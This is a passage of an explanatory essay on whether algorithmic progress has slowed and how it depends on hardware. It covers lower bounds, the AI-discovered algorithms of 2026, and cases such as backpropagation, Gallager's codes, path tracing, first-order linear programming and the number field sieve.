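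Testing whether more computing helps researchers discover better algorithms would require varying their access to it for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. A funder with too many applicants could assign extra computing time by lottery, then run every group's programs on the same machine a few years later. If the groups with more computing wrote better programs, the difference would measure the effect of hardware on discovery. Whitfill and Wu's data can't isolate that effect because the AI companies chose their own budgets, and a company with promising ideas may buy more chips. Even a lottery would probably underestimate the effect, since groups with little computing time could copy methods that the others published.

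## Whether algorithm research has slowed and whether it followed the hardware

Improvements to textbook algorithms became much rarer after the 1970s. In that decade, researchers found the first algorithms for 23 of the 113 families in Sherry and Thompson's survey and improved 34% of the families that already existed. Both rates fell in later decades. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) reports that only 7% of families improved in the 2010s.

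The fall in new families is probably exaggerated. The survey includes a problem only once it appears in a textbook, and problems first studied in the 2010s had little time to reach one. The fall in improvements to known families is harder to dismiss, because the survey takes those improvements from research papers.

Sherry and Thompson suggest three explanations. Many algorithms may already be as fast as they can be, the easy discoveries may have run out, or approximate algorithms may have drawn researchers away from exact ones. (They add that slow progress on exact algorithms may instead have pushed researchers towards approximation.)

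### What a lower bound proves

Showing that an algorithm can't be improved requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every algorithm for the problem, including any not yet discovered, needs at least a certain number of steps. For example, three names can come in six orders. Each comparison between two names has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and no method can always sort three names with only two comparisons.

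There are n! possible orders for n names (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ of them. So k must be at least log₂(n!), which grows like n log n. For a million names the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort makes at most 20 million, so another method that compares names could reduce that maximum by no more than about 8%. The proof covers only methods that compare names, and a program that sorts whole numbers by their digits can take fewer steps.

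Liu compared the best algorithm for each of the 113 families with the best known lower bound. In 64% of families the two had the same growth rate, so the algorithm's asymptotic complexity could not be improved. In another 15% the gap was smaller than a factor of n, and often only logarithmic. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal share as "around half", rather than the 64% in Liu's thesis.

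The 64% includes NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Liu counts exponential algorithms for these problems as optimal, which is generous because even if P ≠ NP, someone might replace a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.5ⁿ. At n = 50, that would cut the work by a factor of almost two million. Leaving these problems out hardly changes the result. Of the 82 families whose upper and lower bounds are both polynomial, 50 (61%) are optimal.

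About 15% of the lower bounds depend on an unproved conjecture, either P ≠ NP or the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH is roughly the conjecture that no method for Boolean satisfiability is much faster in the worst case than trying every assignment. One such bound is for sequence alignment, which finds the fewest single-letter edits that turn one string into another. An n² algorithm has existed since 1968, and in 2015 two teams showed that nothing substantially faster is possible if SETH is true.

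SETH now appears to be false. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) lists a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis among AI's recent discoveries, and SETH can't be true if that weaker hypothesis is false. Only two of Liu's families, sequence alignment and maximum flow, relied on SETH. The disproof also means that some NP-hard problems, such as colouring a network with three colours, can be solved in time that grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, so the older methods for them were not optimal.

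### How much of the slowdown this explains

If 36% of algorithm families still had room to improve and 7% of all families improved in the 2010s, then about 19% of the improvable families did, or 16% if every family that improved became optimal. In the 1970s, at least 33% of all families improved, and the share was higher among improvable families because some were already optimal. Optimal algorithms therefore explain a good part of the decline but not all of it.

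The rest fits the view that the easy discoveries ran out, since the problems still open are the ones that have resisted the most effort. Few of the largest gains remain. Sherry and Thompson found that 31% of families started with an exponential algorithm or worse, and moving from exponential to polynomial time produced their largest improvements. Liu counts at most 4 of the 113 families that could still make a jump of that size, assuming P ≠ NP.

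Textbook problems may also be closer to their limits than most, as Liu points out, because so many people have studied them.

### Approximate algorithms

An approximate algorithm gives an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Solving it exactly for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

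Li and colleagues surveyed 118 problems, using an updated version of Sherry and Thompson's list, and analysed 332 approximate algorithms. Only 28 of the problems had relevant approximate algorithms, and about 20% of the 118 had benefited substantially from them. At any given problem size and error tolerance, 85–90% of problems showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact method. The rest often had very large speedups, because between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems have approximate algorithms that run in polynomial time. Approximation also raised the share of problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35% to 43%.

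These dates don't fit well with the idea that approximation drew researchers away. Li and colleagues write that approximate algorithms "continue to grow", but the share of problems improved by approximate algorithms has stayed at about 8–12% in every decade since the 1970s. If researchers had moved from exact to approximate algorithms in large numbers, that share should have risen as the share improved by exact algorithms fell from 33% to 7%. Approximation now improves about as many problems per decade as exact methods, mainly because exact methods improve so few. Counting improvements doesn't measure effort, though, and approximation may have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate.

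### Memory

Researchers could also have turned from saving steps to saving memory. Processor speed has improved much faster than memory speed, so many programs now spend most of their time waiting for data. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated how much working memory more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems need, beyond the space for the input and the answer. For nearly 80% of the problems, that amount has not improved since the first algorithm. Often there was little to gain, since 84% of the problems need working memory that grows at most in proportion to the input.

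For the other 20% of problems, memory use fell faster than access speed improved for DRAM, the standard type of main memory. DRAM access has become only about 3% faster a year since 2000. DRAM capacity grew 24% a year, and for most of these problems memory use fell faster than that too. The comparison with access speed is loose, because a program can use little memory and still read the same cell many times.

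Saving steps and saving memory can also conflict. For the maximum subarray problem, Shamos's 1978 n log n method was faster than earlier ones but needed more working memory. Kadane's 1982 method did better on both measures. About 17% of the problems have no single algorithm that is best on both, and this share has been rising.

If hardware bottlenecks directed research, memory use should have become a major concern as processors improved faster than memory. Attention to it has grown, but slowly. Even in the 2010s, about two thirds of new algorithms had no analysis of how much memory they need, either in the original paper or in later work.

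### Parallel algorithms and multi-core chips

Researchers measure a parallel algorithm by its work, the total number of steps, and its span, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions in any order. But if half a million processors each add one pair, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they finish in 20 rounds. Each core of an eight-core desktop computer still has to do about 125,000 additions, so the short span makes little difference there.

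Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, collected parallel algorithms for a similar set of problems and found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than serial ones. But most individual parallel algorithms did not improve on the complexity of earlier ones. Li and colleagues report that Tontici found at least one parallel algorithm for over half of the problems, and that progress peaked in the 1980s. They put typical speedups at 10- to 100-fold on personal computers and about a millionfold on supercomputers, depending on the number of processors.

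Research on parallel algorithms peaked about twenty years before most people owned a parallel computer. According to *Models of Parallel Computation*, theorists formulated the standard models in the late 1970s, and the field expanded dramatically in the 1980s and 1990s. Their favourite model let every processor reach any memory cell in a single step, which no real machine could do. Blelloch and Maggs still described the computers of the day as basically sequential in *Parallel Algorithms* (1996). Dual-core desktop processors went on sale in 2005, after clock speeds had stopped rising.

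Hardware may still have influenced this work. A few laboratories had parallel machines in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine. Blelloch and Maggs explain that each gain in sequential speed cost more than the last, which made parallel machines look cheaper. Researchers seem to have been preparing for hardware they expected, but the research didn't reach a second, higher peak when multi-core chips arrived.

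### Hanson's prediction

Hanson expected progress in serial algorithms to slow along with serial hardware, and parallel algorithms to keep improving as before. The textbook surveys mostly contradict him. Improvements to serial algorithms became rarer through the 1980s and 1990s, while SPECint performance was growing by 52% a year, its fastest rate ever. Progress in parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, although parallel hardware kept improving. Tontici found that more problems have had parallel improvements than serial ones, as Hanson would expect, but this was already true long before progress in serial chips slowed.

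Linear programming solvers are better evidence for the pattern Hanson described, because their gains from algorithms and from hardware slowed together. Bixby reported a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2004, or about 66% a year. Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold gain between about 2001 and 2020, or about 12% a year. The hardware gains in the same two sources fell from about 59% a year to 17%. However, the studies used different models and methods, and the solvers may simply have matured at about the time that chips slowed.

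The difference probably comes from how people make each kind of improvement. A researcher can find an algorithm with a better growth rate and prove that it works with pen and paper. But choosing between rules for a linear programming solver takes thousands of test runs, so a faster computer helps directly. Hanson's explanation therefore seems more plausible for software that people improve by experiment than for textbook problems.

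### The AI-generated algorithms of 2026

In October and November 2026, AI models produced better algorithms for several problems on which progress had been slow or had apparently stopped. One was computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Computing it directly from n samples takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n, and mobile phones and MRI scanners use it.

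OpenAI's October algorithm takes n(log n)^(1−ε) operations, where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, ignoring constants, that saves about three operations in every ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, judged that it had no practical value for now but thought the saving might grow. It grew within seven weeks, when OpenAI proved on 24 November that about n√(log n) operations are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and that no method can use fewer than a constant times n√(log n). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

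According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the result applies to linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two existing values and only these operations are counted. Earlier proofs that n log n was the minimum all needed extra restrictions. One from 1973 assumed that no weight was larger than one. The new algorithm avoids these restrictions by processing many inputs together. It uses a fairly simple polynomial to predict almost all of the results exactly, then corrects the few that are wrong.

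For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could be at most 4.5 times faster, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI gave no constants, but the crossover size depends heavily on them. If the new method's constant factor is c times the old one's, the new method is faster only when √(log₂ n) is greater than c, so n must exceed 2 to the power c². With c = 5, the crossover size is about 34 million samples. With c = 10, it is about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could store. The circuit model also ignores the cost of moving data, which takes most of the time in a real FFT.

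The integer multiplication result is even further from practical use. The schoolbook method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Fast methods treat the digits as a signal, take the Fourier transforms of both numbers, multiply the results point by point, and transform back. In 2021, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* brought this approach down to n log n steps, and most experts believed nobody could do better. OpenAI's algorithm takes n(log n)^(1−ε) steps with ε = 2⁻¹⁸². For million-bit numbers, that saves about one step in 2 × 10⁵⁴.

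To a theorist this is still a large advance. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, points out that the improvements of 2007 and 2021 each gained less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed power of log n eventually exceeds. With this ε, however, log n would have to reach 2 to the power 2¹⁸² even to halve the number of steps.

vitalik.eth's explanation helps show why the method needs such large inputs. The method arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions and works along all of them at once, which creates large batches of simple additions and subtractions that take slightly less computation when done together. The grid's length in each dimension must be a different prime number. A ten-dimensional grid therefore needs at least 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 29 positions, or about 6.5 billion, and the reduction appears only when there are many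 dimensions. vitalik.eth describes most of AI's recent algorithms as "galactic", meaning they become worthwhile only at sizes nobody will ever use.

### Whether they reverse the slowdown

The recent results may have ended the slowdown, at least on the measure that showed it. Two of the problems on Liu's list, integer multiplication and matrix multiplication, improved within about two months, while about eight families improved in all of the 2010s. Two months is too short to establish a rate, especially as OpenAI released many of its results together. But the results do show that progress on some problems had stalled because the remaining improvements were too hard for people to find, even where experts believed there were none.

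These discoveries add almost nothing to the speed of real programs, so Sherry and Thompson's yearly rates would barely change. The surveys count any new growth rate as an improvement, whether it saves half the work or one step in 2 × 10⁵⁴. Useful algorithms for the remaining open problems would be stronger evidence of a recovery.

Some of the results also limit further progress. The Fourier transform now has nearly matching upper and lower bounds in the circuit model. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint in which OpenAI argues that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with a proof that a computer has only partly checked. If the proof holds, no method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in close to n² steps, contrary to a long-standing conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also includes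 new lower bounds for arithmetic circuits. If AI keeps proving limits as quickly as it finds algorithms, a lasting slowdown could follow a burst of improvements, because more textbook problems would already have optimal algorithms.

The 2026 results also weaken the case against Hanson. Textbook algorithms had seemed to depend little on hardware because people could discover them with pen and paper. But training the models that found the new ones took far more computation than any laboratory could have performed in the 1970s. Better hardware may therefore now be speeding up discovery even in this part of computer science.

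## Old algorithms that came into use when hardware improved

Five methods seem to have become practical only after hardware improved: neural networks trained by backpropagation, Gallager's error-correcting codes, path tracing, first-order methods for linear programming, and the number field sieve for factoring large numbers. Because all five eventually succeeded, they don't show how often old algorithms come into use, but they help separate what faster machines contributed from what people added later.

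Judging each case requires knowing when someone first described the method, how long it took to run on the computers of the day, when people began to use it widely, and what new ideas they had added by then. If the original version works well on a new machine, hardware was the main thing missing, but if the method works only with the later ideas, better hardware was at most part of the reason it came into use.

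### Backpropagation and the 1989 digit reader

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed curve. Backpropagation is the standard way to find good weights:

1. Run a training example through the network and compare the output with the right answer.
2. Work backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
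3. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat with the next example.

In backpropagation, the backward step takes only about twice as much computation as the forward step, however many weights the network has. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward run for each.

Several people found backpropagation independently from 1970 onwards, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. The network had 9,760 weights, and the training set had 7,291 images of single digits, each 16 pixels square. Training took 23 passes through the images, which ran for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 5% of the digits in a separate test set.

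One forward pass through this network takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions. If the backward pass takes twice as many operations, the whole training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the workstation performed roughly 250,000 a second.

Three days was a bearable wait, and by the late 1990s banks were reading cheques with descendants of this network. Backpropagation was therefore useful long before its big success in 2012, though only for small tasks. In a 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, Naomi Freundlich was already attributing the revival of neural networks largely to cheap memory, more computer power and better learning rules. That revival faded in the 1990s even though computers kept getting faster.

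### Karpathy's rerun

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network from its published description. The original images are lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days, which is about 3,000 times faster. He then replaced parts of the method with later inventions, one after another.

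| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Rerun with the 1989 method | 82 |
| Newer way of scoring errors during training | 87 |
| Newer optimizer (AdamW) as well | 72 |
| Randomly shifted copies of the images as well, 60 passes | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler units as well, 80 passes | 32 |
| 1989 method with 50,000 training images, 100 passes | 54 |
| All the newer methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

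Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Rectified linear units output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative and leave a positive sum unchanged.

Speed alone left the accuracy about where it was. The fall from 102 mistakes to 82 probably comes from the substitute images and from details that Karpathy had to guess. Later methods cut the mistakes by about 60%, at the price of almost four times as much training. Karpathy worked out that this would have lengthened the 1989 run from three days to almost twelve. LeCun's team could have afforded that, so what they lacked was the methods. (A difference of five or ten mistakes on a test this small could easily be luck, but the fall from 82 to 32 is too large for that.)

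Faster machines may still have helped people find those methods. A hundred trial runs of the 1989 network would have taken ten months on the workstation but take two and a half hours on the laptop. More data would also have been harder to use on the workstation. Even if someone had collected and labelled 50,000 images, training on them for 100 passes would have taken three months, because it requires about 30 times as many steps as the original run.

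Karpathy soon ran out of improvements, because many later inventions help mainly with much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller in 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. His small network trained more slowly on an A100, a powerful graphics chip for AI, than on the laptop's ordinary processor. A network this small, fed one image at a time, uses little of the chip's capacity to do many calculations at once.

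### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

By the 2000s many researchers thought that backpropagation alone couldn't train deep networks, which have many layers. The error signal tends to shrink exponentially as it moves back through the layers, so the early layers barely learn. The best programs for reading MNIST digits got around this with convolution, which reuses the same few weights across the image, or by training the layers one at a time before training them together.

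Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain deep networks didn't work or just needed more training than anyone had tried. They used neither convolution nor layer-by-layer training. They trained networks with 1.3 to 12 million weights on a single GTX 280, a video-game graphics card, using what they called an "ancient algorithm". Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, the computer slightly rotated, stretched and distorted every digit, so images hardly ever repeated.

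The largest network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The earlier records, set by more complicated methods, were 39 and 40 errors. The difference is too small to prove that the plain network was better, but it performed at least about as well. In 2003, a plain network with a single layer of 800 units between input and output had misread 70.

Training the largest network took 114.5 hours on the graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's ordinary processor. The processor would have needed about six months. Training involved over 10¹⁵ weight updates, which would have taken the 1989 workstation more than 700 years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

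Their result is good evidence for that on this task, but not every part of the method was old. The elastic distortions, which imitate the small wobbles of a writer's hand, came from a 2003 paper, and Cireşan and colleagues say that networks of this size couldn't have handled new digits without a steady supply of altered images. Distorting the images took 93 seconds per pass on the ordinary processor, so they moved part of that work to the graphics card as well.

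Before 2007 the card's speed was hard to use for anything but graphics, because programmers had to express any other calculation as a series of drawing operations. Researchers had run neural networks that way in 2005, with modest speedups. Then Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers write for its graphics chips in a language similar to C. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), published a year after the same group's first paper, reported that graphics chips had become more than 50 times faster than ordinary processors at this work.

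### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs have to name the main object in a photograph. Their entry, which combined several networks, left the right label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone working on image recognition was using neural networks.

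AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which two GTX 580 graphics cards completed in five to six days. The 1989 workstation would have needed roughly 60,000 years. No improvement in method available in 2012 could have made up for that difference, so faster hardware was necessary.

AlexNet needed more than faster hardware. It used convolution, as LeCun's digit reader had, but also rectified linear units and dropout. In a test on small images, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a network with rectified units reached a given training error about six times faster than one with the older kind. Without dropout, AlexNet learned its training photographs too closely and did worse on new ones. It also needed ImageNet, which other researchers had assembled from the web, paid people to label, and released in 2009.

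These additions matter more for AlexNet than for the digit networks of 2010. Even so, AlexNet's inventors expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve their results without new ideas, and graphics card memory was one of the main limits on the network's size. Cireşan's group had also won several image-recognition contests with convolutional networks on graphics chips in 2011, before dropout existed. Neural networks could hardly have taken over image recognition without graphics chips, but they would probably have done so without the ideas of 2012, perhaps a year or two later.

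LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, claims more broadly that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced the whole history of neural network research. The rerun of his network supports this, though researchers in 1989 could have made much better use of the machines they had.

### Gallager's error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, but he didn't provide a practical code that reaches it. Robert Gallager came close with the low-density parity-check codes in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. These codes use many simple checks, each covering only a few bits of the message. In a typical design, every check requires six particular bits to contain an even number of ones, and every bit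 belongs to three checks.

The decoder begins with a probability that each bit is a one, based on the received signal. Each check covers six bits, and the decoder revises the probability for each bit using the other five. It then combines the results from each bit's three checks and repeats the process. After tens of rounds, the bits usually settle on values that satisfy all the checks.

This works best with long blocks, which were impractical to decode in 1960, and Gallager could test only codes of a few hundred bits. Satellite television now uses blocks of 64,800 bits. With three checks per bit, such a block has 194,400 connections between bits and checks. Updating each connection twice per round for 50 rounds takes about 19 million updates. An IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers of the early 1960s, did about 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. Even at one operation per update, it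 would have needed more than three minutes for a block that a television receiver has to decode in about a millisecond. Its memory held 32,768 numbers, too few to store one for each connection.

Most engineers forgot about Gallager's codes for thirty years. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes, which also revise probabilities over many rounds and got surprisingly close to Shannon's limit. Soon afterwards David MacKay and Radford Neal, among others, rediscovered Gallager's codes and found that long ones did about as well. Gallager's codes came into use in satellite television in the mid-2000s, and later in Wi-Fi and 5G phone networks.

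The main later idea was to make the codes irregular, so that some bits belong to many more checks than others, but Gallager's original regular design already provides nearly all of the saving in transmitter power once the hardware can handle it. Shannon's theory sets a minimum for the power a transmitter needs when half the transmitted bits are extra. A transmitter that uses no code needs almost nine times that minimum to get only one bit in 100,000 wrong. Gallager's design, with very long blocks, needs about 1.24 times the minimum, and the best irregular codes, from 2001, need about 1.001 times.

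But slow computers explain only part of the delay, because hardware was probably good enough to discover how well long codes worked at least ten years before anyone did. A minicomputer of the early 1980s could have run those 19 million updates in minutes, which is far too slow for a receiver but fast enough for research. Michael Tanner generalised Gallager's work in 1981, but few people took it up. Engineers became interested only after turbo codes succeeded.

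### Path tracing

To make a realistic picture of an imaginary scene, a program must calculate how much light reaches the camera from every visible point. In 1980 Turner Whitted described a way to do this for mirrors, glass and sharp shadows by following a ray backwards from the camera through each pixel and on to whatever it hits next. One of his pictures took 74 minutes on a VAX computer.

James Kajiya's path tracing (1986) also covers the soft light that bounces between ordinary surfaces. The program follows many paths from each pixel, picks a random new direction at every bounce, and averages the light arriving along them. The method is simple and handles almost any scene, but the average is noisy. The noise falls in proportion to the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many paths.

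One of Kajiya's pictures, 512 pixels square with 40 paths per pixel, took 1,221 minutes on an IBM 3081 mainframe, or about 143 paths a second. At that speed, a 90-minute film with 24 frames a second would have taken 300 years to render, and the frames would have been much too small and grainy for a cinema.

Film studios used approximations that needed less computation until the 2000s. *Monster House* (2006) was one of the first animated features made almost entirely with path tracing, and by the mid-2010s Disney and Pixar had moved their main rendering programs to it. Researchers had found better ways to choose the random directions and to sort a scene into nested boxes so that a ray can skip most of the objects. These saved a lot of computation, but the programs still followed Kajiya's basic method. The switch also depended on the cost of labour, because with the older techniques artists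 had to place extra lights by hand to imitate bounced light. As computing got cheaper, it made sense to have the computer simulate the bounced light instead.

Games have a sixtieth of a second to draw each picture. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, tracing one path per pixel requires about 124 million paths a second, some 870,000 times Kajiya's rate. In 2018 Nvidia began selling graphics chips with special circuits for finding which object a ray hits. According to the company, the chips traced 10 billion rays a second, compared with about 1 billion for the previous generation. A path-traced version of the 1997 game *Quake II* came out in 2019.

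One path per pixel still gives a picture that is mostly noise. Real-time programs reduce the noise by reusing results from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, and recently by using a neural network to fill in the rest. Researchers developed the most effective of these techniques from about 2017. Without them, matching even Kajiya's 40 paths per pixel would take 40 times as much computation. Faster hardware was therefore almost enough for films, where each frame can take hours to render, but not for games.

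### First-order methods for linear programming

The simplex and interior-point methods both have to solve large systems of equations repeatedly. That work is hard to divide among thousands of small processors because each stage depends on the one before. First-order methods avoid solving these systems by using only the slope of the problem at the current point. Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa studied methods of this type in the 1950s. The version used in today's first-order solvers, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, dates from around 2008–2011.

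Suppose the problem is to choose amounts x, none of them negative, that minimise a cost c·x while satisfying the constraints Ax = b. The method also keeps a price y for each constraint. Every round has two steps, where τ and σ are small step sizes:

x′ = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x))

The first step of each round changes the plan to make it cheaper at current prices, and the second adjusts the price of every constraint that the plan doesn't meet exactly. The only heavy computation is multiplying the table of coefficients A by a list of numbers twice per round, which is easy to split among thousands of processors.

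Each round takes little computation, but the method may need hundreds of thousands of rounds, while an interior-point method usually finishes in fewer than a hundred. This made it a poor choice for most models on ordinary processors. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read A from memory. If A has 10 million nonzero entries at 12 bytes each, a round reads about 240 megabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, a processor takes four minutes to run 100,000 rounds. A graphics chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second takes eight seconds.

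The textbook version often converges too slowly even on a graphics chip. In 2021 a team at Google and several universities published PDLP, which first rescales the problem, then adjusts its step sizes as it runs and regularly restarts from an average of recent points. The restarts matter most because they counter the method's tendency to circle around the answer, so that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one restart to the next. In 2023 Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang moved the method to graphics chips and found it competitive with a leading commercial solver on many standard models. Developers of several commercial solvers have since added their own versions.

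First-order methods reach a relative error of about one in 10,000 fairly quickly but can take very long to reach one in 100 million, which interior-point methods manage routinely. Still, first-order methods have become a good third option for very large models, alongside simplex and interior-point methods. That required both a different kind of chip and new mathematics. They are a recent exception to the standstill after 2004 that Bixby reported in standard linear programming algorithms.

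### The number field sieve

RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of factoring a number N that is the product of two large primes. The fastest known methods for factoring N look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For example, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91. The difference between 10 and 3 is 7 and their sum is 13, which are the prime factors of 91.

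For a large N nobody can find such a pair directly. A sieve instead collects billions of smaller relations between numbers that have only small prime factors, then uses linear algebra to combine some of them into two matching squares. The quadratic sieve did this in the early 1980s. John Pollard proposed the number field sieve in 1988, and other mathematicians soon extended it to all numbers. It uses a more elaborate kind of arithmetic to keep the numbers smaller, so more of them turn out to have only small factors. Its running time grows roughly as

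exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The quadratic sieve and Pollard's number field sieve take about the same computer time on numbers of around 100 digits, and the number field sieve is faster on larger ones. Volunteers using a network of computers factored the first difficult 100-digit number in 1988, so hardware was fast enough to make Pollard's method useful almost as soon as he proposed it. In 1993–94, about 600 people used the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit challenge number. Two years later, the number field sieve factored a 130-digit one in a fraction of the computer time, and it has held the record for such numbers ever since.

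Better hardware can still extend the reach of an older algorithm. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski (2026) describe a version of the quadratic sieve that runs entirely on graphics chips. In July 2026 they used it to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit number. The number field sieve, a better algorithm, was used to factor the same number 27 years earlier, in 1999.

The latest records come from the same number field sieve on different chips.

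| Number | Size | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | 2019 | About 900 years on one processor core |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | About 2,700 years on one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | About 13 years on one graphics chip |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | About 30 years on one graphics chip |

The first two figures are from *RSA-240 Factored* and *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Both computations used CADO-NFS, a free program, on ordinary processors.

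Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, adapted CADO-NFS to run on graphics chips to factor RSA-260, with help from Devin, the company's AI coding agent. kjfriedo summarises Lu's account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sieving, the search for relations, took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 chip-days, the linear algebra took 467, and most of the rest was spent choosing polynomials at the start. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. Lu put the total cost at about $414,000 and said sieving was about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods.

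Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, says in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be 8,100 core-years, so each graphics chip did the work of about 600 of the older processor cores. Lu also tuned the program, so the gain isn't purely from hardware, but he didn't introduce a new factoring algorithm.

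Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the next record, set with Anthropic's Claude, 16 days after Lu's. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the run took ten days and about 30 chip-years. By the formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one, or about 35 chip-years at Lu's efficiency. If the two runs used similar chips, they were about equally efficient.

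Graphics chips could be programmed for general computation from 2007, but the record computations of 2019 and 2020 still ran on ordinary processors. Rewriting a complicated program for a very different chip takes a lot of skilled work, which the coding agents greatly reduced. Part of the delay therefore came from the programming work, and better hardware ended it only indirectly, by making the agents possible.

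A larger budget would let the method factor only somewhat larger numbers. By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and would cost nearly $30 million at Lu's prices. A 2,048-bit number, the usual size for RSA keys today, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as RSA-896, an estimate that *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also gives. Even if chips doubled in speed every two years, they would take 70 years to become that many times faster.

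New ideas could shorten that time. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys. The formula for the number field sieve's running time always rested on unproved assumptions, and the best fully proved bound, from 1992, grew much faster. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, describes an AI-written paper of November 2026 with a factoring algorithm whose running time is proved without such assumptions and falls in the same class of growth rates. The number field sieve had already been setting records for 30 years without a proof, and the new algorithm has no practical effect on encryption.

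### How much of the wait was for hardware

| Method | First described | Cost on early machines | Wide use | Main later additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970–1986 | Three days for a small digit reader | After 2012 | Dropout, rectified units, much larger datasets |
| Gallager's codes | 1960 | Over three minutes for a block that now takes a millisecond | Mid-2000s | Irregular checks |
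| Path tracing | 1986 | 20 hours for one small picture | Films by the mid-2010s, some games from 2019 | Better sampling, noise removal |
| First-order linear programming | 1950s | Too many rounds to compete on most models | From 2023 | Restarts, rescaling |
| Number field sieve | 1988 | Cheaper than its rival above about 100 digits | Mid-1990s | Programs rewritten for graphics chips |

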